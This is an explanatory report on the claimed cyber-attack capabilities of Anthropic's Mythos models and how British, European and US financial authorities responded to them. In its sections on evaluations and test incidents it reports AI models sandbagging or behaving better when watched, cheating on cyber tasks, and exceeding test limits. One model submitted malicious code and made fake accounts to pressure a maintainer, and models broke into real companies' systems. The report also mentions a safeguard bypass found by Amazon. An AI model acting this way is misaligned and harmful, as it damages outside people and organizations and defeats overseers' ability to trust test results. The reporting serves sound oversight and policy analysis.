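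Epoch found no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may not be due to the model alone, because Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of usage at the time, and organizations that spend many times more on looking for flaws will find more with any decent tool. The closest to a fair comparison is a private Anthropic benchmark, in which Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5 percent of the time. That gap is much smaller than the one Anthropic reported for Firefox exploits.

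Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. The security firm XBOW, which had access to the model, was more impressed and called it substantially better than earlier models at finding likely flaws, especially when the model could read the source code.

Bank examiners can press slow banks to patch known flaws sooner, but faster patching does not protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

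### Attempts to repeat the finds with cheaper models

The sceptics' most cited experiment came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the code behind two of Anthropic's showcase findings to small, cheap models, some of which anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and while one model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it, a third labelled the code "robust".

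The models had a good deal of help. Fort showed them the right function and explained what it did, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it on its own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the OpenBSD question also hinted at the kind of error to look for. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not show that small models could find and weaponize the flaw from start to finish.

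A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the developers had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions of the code. Every run found the flaw in the old version, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version also reported a flaw. A scanner with those error rates that checked 1,000 pieces of code, one of them faulty, would catch the faulty one and raise about 666 false alarms. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because repaired code closely resembles the faulty original, but someone would still have to review each one.

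Semgrep, another security company, ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the right files and some tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. According to the penetration tester's essay, none found either flaw, and most failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the exact function.

AISLE replied with *System Over Model*, which describes a scanning system that breaks the work into small steps for a cheap model. The system rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw for under $100, according to *System Over Model, Tested* by clearbluejar, an independent researcher. The researcher ran the same system over about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result. Results that change between runs are a poor basis for saying that a model can or cannot do something.

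Cheap models can recognize some serious flaws once a person or another program has narrowed the search. This supports the sceptics' view on finding flaws, the area where Epoch also considered the gain least certain. It does little to undermine the claim about exploits, because Fort asked the models only to describe an attack, not to build one.

### What software maintainers confirmed

Software maintainers have to decide whether each reported flaw is real, and they usually have no reason to favor an AI company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in one release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed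 code to the effort.

Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort, but it generally doesn't build the attack to check. A high rating therefore does not mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug. Most of the bugs need to be combined with others to get past Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla also gives some of the credit to its own software, which directs the model to particular files and makes it prove each bug with a test. The same setup had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6.

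Some of Firefox's defenses held against Mythos Preview. Researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Its engineers saw in the logs that Mythos Preview tried that route many times and failed. This is one of the few pieces of public evidence on the model's performance against a deliberate defense, and it supports redesigning a weak spot over fixing its flaws one at a time. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thought that the technology favors defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly.

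The result for curl was very different. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs in over twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). After several hours of checking, the curl team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a genuine flaw of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more or subtler problems than earlier AI tools, which had led to two to three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

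Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, which may partly explain why the single scan in May found little. The scan probably also missed a fair number of vulnerabilities, because other tools kept finding them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 flaws that curl had recently disclosed by the end of June. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

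That month Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five (11 percent) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The 11 percent figure somewhat understates the quality of the reports, because curl had become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses.

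The Firefox result is probably the better guide for a sector regulator. Few hospitals or utilities run in-house software that has been reviewed as closely as curl, and a tool that finds few flaws in curl could still find many in a billing system that nobody has reviewed for ten years.

### The marketing objection

Stenberg called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". An AI company does gain when people think its model is dangerous, because a model that can break into anything sounds worth paying for, and holding it back makes customers want it more. Outsiders also could not easily test the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model while telling everyone else "you can't evaluate it yourself", and who wanted to know what role humans had played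 in the finds.

Critics and supporters of Mythos Preview both had interests at stake. AISLE competes with the product it criticized, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier, who called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, apparently advises the company. Most of the firms that praised Mythos Preview had received it free. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replied to people who thought his own video about the model was too alarmist, and he put the odds that they were right at 50/50.

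The developer of Mythos Preview had a motive to exaggerate, which was a good reason for outsiders to check its claims. AISI, which had no product to sell, found a clear improvement in the model's ability to carry out attacks. Epoch set out to test the charge of hype and concluded that the jump in exploits was real. The charge is more convincing when applied to the impression that only Mythos could find such flaws.

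Many sceptics had heard a similar warning before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied how people might misuse them. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

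GPT-2 is weak evidence about Mythos because OpenAI was guessing at how people might use a text generator, and nobody could check the guess in advance. Anthropic, by contrast, claimed that specific programs contained specific flaws, which Mozilla could look for and fix. Sceptics are right that the feared harm did not arrive with GPT-2. AI-written spam and fake articles became common only some years later, with much better and cheaper models. The more useful lesson from 2019 is that outsiders had a similar model only about six months after OpenAI held GPT-2 back.

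### What a benchmark score leaves out

A bank supervisor wants to know whether the model could get into the banks she supervises, and no benchmark measures that. AISI's range is closest to a small organization with old software and nobody watching the network at night. That describes a rural hospital or a small utility better than a large bank, so the same result should worry a health regulator more than a supervisor of large banks. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and active defenders. Until it publishes results from them, a regulator could ask a few firms with access to the model to try it on a copy of their own network, with their security team working as usual, and to report how far it got before someone noticed.

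Cost matters because it determines who can attack and how often. A full attempt at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, which suggests about $425 an attempt. If three in ten attempts succeed, each takeover of the practice network costs about $1,400, far less than 20 hours of a skilled attacker's time would cost. Failed attempts matter little to an intruder if nobody notices them, but on a defended network each one risks discovery, so the real cost could be much higher.

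The model's scores in AISI's tests were still rising when it reached its spending limit, so they probably understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders will therefore have to spend more on finding exploits in their systems than attackers spend. Large banks can probably afford that, but small ones would have to depend on their software suppliers.

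The regulator also needs to know when people without Anthropic's permission will have the same ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose safeguards users can remove. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

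If open models lag by four to seven months, counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this calculation because its comparison doesn't include the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In a later test, Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, was still well behind the leading American systems on exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A supervisor could reasonably plan for a gap of less than a year and revise the date as new tests appear.

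### Why outsiders cannot check everything

Testers need the developer's cooperation. Some governments have secured it by agreement, but most outsiders have to take what the company offers. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited for weeks, and then accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), a firm that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need to see a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and that without this access governments may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims.

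Apollo's argument rests largely on the fact that models increasingly recognize tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes cases in which models deliberately underperformed or behaved better because they knew someone was watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that it is also getting harder to monitor models as they work.

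A model can recognize a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its own audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same family, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

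This problem affects tests of conduct more than tests of hacking. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the network as a test. A model that fails may lack the skill or may not have tried. Regulators should treat a success as fairly solid evidence of ability and a failure as weak evidence of safety.

Even a success needs checking, because models sometimes cheat. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI treats its counts as minimums because its detector may have missed some cases. A model that takes a shortcut can score well without the skill the task was meant to measure, and a regulator who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether that happened.

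Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to predict. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately left the test connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted and has since tightened its security.

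Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four, which it found only while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A banking or health regulator with no specialist laboratory would be unwise to run such tests itself. It will usually have to work from someone else's report, and it should ask the testers what they requested from the developer but did not get, and whether the developer could change the text before publication.

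## How British, European and global financial authorities responded

In April 2026, most financial authorities outside the United States had to advise banks about a model they could not test. British officials could consult AISI, but the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks, had no access to Mythos Preview, and neither did those banks. With little information beyond Anthropic's account and other people's tests, these authorities mostly published reminders of banks' existing duties.

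### Supervising without the model

ECB supervisors were gathering information about Mythos and planned to use their regular conversations with bank staff to ask how prepared the banks were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). They had not scheduled a special meeting with top executives like the one at the US Treasury. The plan became known on April 16, while many finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

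In late April, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly urged the EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It argued that European banks could not otherwise realistically test their systems against an attacker who had the model, The Next Web reports. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, the White House was using Mythos through the National Security Agency while opposing Anthropic's plan to give it to 70 more organizations. No EU government had access at the time.

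In May the Europeans were offered a partial substitute. Anthropic would brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, on the threats Mythos posed to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Such a briefing gives officials the developer's own account, roughly what Bessent and Powell had in April, but no way to check it.

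Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, rejected lack of access to Claude Mythos as an excuse for inaction, because criminals might soon have similar technology. When the ECB summoned the 111 banks it supervises directly, he warned that attackers could now reverse-engineer a patch within 30 minutes, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. He also wanted the US institutions at the session to share what they had learned from testing. This was a sensible request, because a bank that has run Mythos on its own systems can tell others which kinds of software were vulnerable and how many fixes its staff could handle in a week, without disclosing its unpatched flaws.

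The ESRB reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest cyber models first mainly to US institutions, then to a few other countries, and later to institutions in some EU member states. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing a US export control directive. Japan's three largest banks had seemed likely to get Mythos in May, which Insurance Journal (2026) said could leave Europe further behind. It is unclear whether British banks had Mythos. Bailey told Parliament in July that many firms were already using the latest models available to them, but that he could not disclose what individual firms did.

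The EU has a strong interest in access to the models, and the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for measures to secure it. It adds that the EU's single market in finance will fragment if only some countries or kinds of institution get the models. Bailey, by contrast, considers some restriction an important part of managing the danger, though the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists "differing access to AI capabilities" among the causes of higher cyber risk.

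Bailey's concern is reasonable, because each additional user is another way for a model to leak. But a bank in Lisbon probably runs much of the same software as a bank in New York, and an attacker can choose whichever has had less help. AISLE's experiments with cheap models suggest that banks without Mythos could still find some of their serious flaws, but they would have more trouble judging how an attacker with Mythos could exploit those flaws.

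### The British statement of May 15

The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on May 15. They claimed that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do so faster and at lower cost. They also listed what they expected of the banks, insurers and other firms they regulate.

Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set a strategy and oversee the people who manage them. Budgets should reflect the threat, including the added risk from systems that their makers no longer support, and firms should consider whether they have the right insurance. Firms should be able to rank and fix more vulnerabilities, faster and more often, using automation where appropriate and limiting the risk that the fixes cause problems.

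The authorities also want firms to know which outside applications, code libraries and services connect to their networks, including open-source software, and to be ready when a supplier reports many flaws at once. Firms should control who can access which systems, and protect their networks and data, to limit what an attacking model can target. They should consider automated defenses that can work at the attacker's speed. They should also be able to recover quickly from a disruption, and the authorities refer them to recovery practices published in October 2025.

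In a note at the end, the authorities explain that they meant only to bring existing messages together, not to introduce new expectations. But existing duties can become more demanding. Under British rules, firms are expected to keep their important services running through "severe but plausible" disruption. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey argues that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. A payments firm that had planned for losing one data center for a day might now have to plan for losing two suppliers at once, even though the wording of the rule has not changed.

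The May statement gave firms no evidence for its opening claim and no indication of how uncertain it was. Bailey had recently warned that frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. His July letter, eight weeks after the statement, was much more careful. He made the same point as AISI about well-defended targets, and added that the best models still seemed to struggle to work reliably and covertly in harder conditions and could be expensive to use at scale.

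He did not expect these limits to last, because models had repeatedly overcome constraints sooner than experts predicted. Still, a small insurer deciding in May how much to spend would have benefited from the same caveats. The authorities probably could have included them, since AISI had published its first results, with their limitations, a month earlier.

### The July warnings

On July 7 the ESRB, the ECB and the Bank of England all published on the subject. The ESRB's formal warning, adopted by its board on June 25, is the most pessimistic of the three. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defenders over the next few years but to favor attackers in the meantime, and it finds that no fully effective framework exists to contain the risk if many institutions are hit together. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets backed the warning, according to Regulation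 Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

The ESRB's reasoning is based on how banks handle vulnerabilities. A bank's staff assess each flaw, fix the dangerous ones first and leave the minor ones for later. That works while serious flaws are rare. But if a team can assess and fix 20 critical flaws a week and better models start finding 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week. The team must then either skip some testing and risk an outage, or keep testing and leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

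Setting minor flaws aside is also less safe than it was, because a model can chain several into a serious attack. Elderson told banks to treat vulnerabilities they once considered minor as urgent, Startmag reports. But if every flaw is urgent, the queue of urgent fixes gets longer and staff lose their best way of deciding what to fix first. It may be more practical to rank systems and start with those that outsiders can reach from the internet.

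Because a patch can show attackers where the flaw is, the ESRB also expects "unpatchable" windows, in which an exploit arrives before even a diligent bank has finished testing the fix. If attackers can reverse-engineer the fix in 30 minutes, as Elderson's figure suggests, a bank that needs two days to test it would be exposed for most of that time. It would need other protection in the meantime, such as disconnecting the system from the internet.

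The ESRB's longer note ends with three scenarios. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and crypto firms, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services gain lasting access to the systems of large EU banks, which notice oddities but dismiss them as noise. In the worst, a hostile state attacks payment and clearing systems while spreading disinformation, and leaks the model so that criminals join in. The ESRB assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. In all three, European institutions lack proper access to comparable models, so the scenarios also support the ESRB's case for that access.

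The ESRB's warning does not oblige banks to do anything. The ECB went further the same day with a letter to the chief executives of the banks it supervises, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, relied on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which already governs how financial firms manage technology risk. But she asked each bank for a plan by October 31, with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The law firm A&O Shearman called this a "material escalation" in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

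Under Buch's annex, banks should first identify and protect whatever outsiders can reach, then speed up patching, with contracts that oblige their technology suppliers to keep up. They should watch their logs and network traffic more closely, assume that some attackers will get in anyway, and divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move far. They should rehearse for attacks that come quickly and in large numbers.

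Buch told banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 cyber resilience test. This may be the most useful request, though it is the least novel. Each bank has its own list of these weaknesses, its supervisors know what is on it, and the reasons to fix them don't depend on Anthropic's claims.

Buch also gave banks time for the work by postponing an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February and offering to adjust inspections case by case. The Fed and the OCC had made similar allowances for the largest US banks in May, but the public learned of them from anonymous sources. The ECB's letter was public, so any bank could see what relief others were getting. Smaller eurozone banks, which national authorities supervise, did not have to send the ECB a plan.

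The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, thought the outcome would depend on how fast models improved, how soon malicious users got them, and how well firms adapted. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee expected trouble even if things went fairly well, because firms would have to patch so much and so often that the patching itself could cause outages across connected services, even before any attack.

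### Why shared suppliers put the whole system at risk

Many banks rely on the same few suppliers, which makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1 percent chance of an outage on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 depend on one supplier with a 1 percent chance of failing, they all go down together about one day in a hundred. Both cases average one outage a day, but all 100 banks failing at once could stop a country's payments.

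Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, notes in a July bulletin that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of commercial software, open-source software and outside suppliers. The ESRB adds that the damage from a flaw in a shared component would depend on how much of the market uses it. The ESRB worries most about clearing houses and payment systems, because banks have few alternatives if one stops working.

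A bank cannot solve this alone, and it may not try hard enough. Adrian and colleagues note that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. A bank pays the full cost of its own security but bears only part of the losses when a break-in spreads to others, so it will tend to spend too little. This is a good reason for regulators to require more security than each bank would choose.

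Regulators also have to deal with the financial sector's suppliers. Under Britain's critical third party regime, the Treasury can designate a technology company whose failure would threaten the financial system, and the financial authorities can then supervise the services it provides to the sector. Bailey told Parliament on July 9 that he expected the first designations within days. He was also concerned about suppliers too small to qualify, some of which serve several industries, and about the energy and telecoms companies that banks need to operate. The regime would not give the authorities control over an AI developer's unreleased model.

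Preventing every break-in is unrealistic, so authorities are paying more attention to recovery. Bailey describes two options for the most important services. One is a "bare metal" rebuild, in which a firm reconstructs its systems from nothing in an isolated environment so that it does not restore the attacker's access along with the data. The other is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service while the main one is down. In June, Australian regulators asked institutions to keep working on back-up payment arrangements, according to Capital Brief's *Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*. These measures are expensive, but they protect against faulty updates and supplier bankruptcies as well as models like Mythos.

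### When tests reached real companies

The evidence changed over the summer, when AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company called it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cases at the end of July and the last by September 9. Its models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta reported a case in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

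The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in August that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That is less plausible than it was in April, because these disclosures involved outside organizations that could contradict a false account. Admitting that its product broke into someone else's network is also a risky way for a company to advertise. AISI, which sells no models, had a similar accident in its own tests.

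Bailey had written on July 9 that success in simulations did not prove success against real targets. For financial supervisors, the incidents partly answered that caveat. But a company that a model broke into by accident may have had much weaker defenses than a large bank, and the disclosures cover only the cases that developers noticed. Still, the incidents showed that an AI model could break into a firm even if no criminal wanted to attack it.

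On August 28, four weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, Bailey warned in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. He called it the most immediate concern for the financial system, in a year with a war in the Middle East and very high share prices. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) connects the warning with the test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI.

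The letter asks financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, and to be able to restore critical systems from bare metal. Governments may find it harder to act on Bailey's call for safe model release because many countries, according to Seers's Reuters report on the letter, have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

In its October paper, *Frontier and agentic AI*, Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, discussed what AI agents are allowed to do. It argued that the consequences depend on an agent's access and the controls around it as well as its ability. A bank can limit what its own agents can reach, but it cannot do this for an agent in a developer's laboratory. The paper leaves existing frameworks in place and creates no new requirements.

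### The case for restating old duties, and its limits

Publishing a reminder treats firms more fairly than calling a private meeting. Every British firm could read the same statement on the same day, so nobody had an advantage to trade on, whereas five American chief executives heard a warning that other banks had to piece together from the press. British banks' lawyers also had a written text, with a note that it created no new expectations, so they did not have to guess what an official had meant. Reminders are quick to issue, and most of the work they cover, such as replacing unsupported systems, is worth doing even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated.

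Reminding firms of a duty does little about those that ignored it. The British authorities wrote that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become more exposed, so they knew that some had. Their statement sets no deadline for fixing critical flaws and does not require firms to report back. British supervisors are following up in their regular contacts with firms, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any firm patches faster than it did in April. The ECB's method is better here because it produces plans that supervisors can compare across banks. But it still relies on what each bank writes about itself, so supervisors would need to test some of the promises.

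The other problem is how long the responses took. The British statement came 38 days after Anthropic's announcement, the ECB's letter came after 91 days, and the banks' plans were due after 207 days (almost seven months). Buch did tell banks to begin without delay. But AISI had found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Even if Mythos gave defenders a longer lead than usual, much of it had passed before the ECB could compare the banks' plans.

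A duty placed on banks also cannot make a software company fix its product. Buch reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for the risks of services they outsource, which is fair for choices they control. A small bank can change its office supplier, but it has little hope of making a global cloud or operating system company patch faster. A public authority making the same demand on behalf of all banks would have more influence.

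Pressure for a stronger response grew in the autumn. In October, during the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, Anthropic itself asked governments for binding AI rules and named unequal access to defensive tools as one of the risks to banks, according to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). Anthropic had some control over that access because it had chosen its first partners, though the US government later limited its choices. On December 3, Risk.net reported a call for European authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by big technology companies (Clancy, 2026, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*).

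Supervisors could respond quickly with temporary measures. They might, for example, let banks install emergency fixes on internet-facing systems after shortened testing, provided the banks can undo the change and report any outage. They could also collect banks' complaints about slow suppliers and take them to the companies jointly. Both measures would involve some mistakes, but a supervisor can withdraw a temporary permission after a few months if it causes more outages than it prevents. That makes it a more reasonable response to an uncertain claim than a permanent rule that takes two years to write.

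## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US order in June was much stronger than the British statement in May and the ECB's letter in July, which reminded firms of their duties. On June 12, a day after a private warning from Amazon, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and rested on a claim that the public could not see and Anthropic disputed.

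### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the White House's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary process for cooperation on new models. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that program by early June.

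Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials did not object. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to the company, who told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. Both sources were on Anthropic's side of the dispute.

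Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the news reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that the hacking skills of every leading model worried him, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

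On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction. By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night when he realized this, and Lutnick replied that that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

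### What an "is-informed" letter lets the government do

Export controls require companies to get a license before they send certain sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department usually sets them by publishing rules, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation or public reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China, often before it issued a broader public rule.

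Lutnick's letter went much further, requiring a license for any foreign person anywhere "until further notice" and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy Bloomberg obtained and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted in part. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, a power Commerce had apparently never used. He did not give any facts behind this risk or explain why a rule about a handful of hostile countries should apply to Britain and Canada.

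Lawyers also doubted whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, since the model stays on servers in the United States and the user receives only its answers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

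To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats handing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as shipping it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the handover reveals the technology, and Fable users never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could argue that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also, with enough work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing that program as a deemed export.

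*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a better argument for the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible. If a model's answer contains information someone needs to build a cyberweapon, the answer itself may be controlled technology. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet only if Anthropic's filters could not separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

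No court ruled on the objections to the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer and face the same unresolved objections.

### Two accounts of the danger

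David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest official account. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable's guardrails could fail, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, he said, and the government reluctantly issued the order. Sacks compared the result of the bypass to a working cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

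In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the concern narrow and unexplained, and wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order, and found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later ran a proper comparison, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one example of an exploit.

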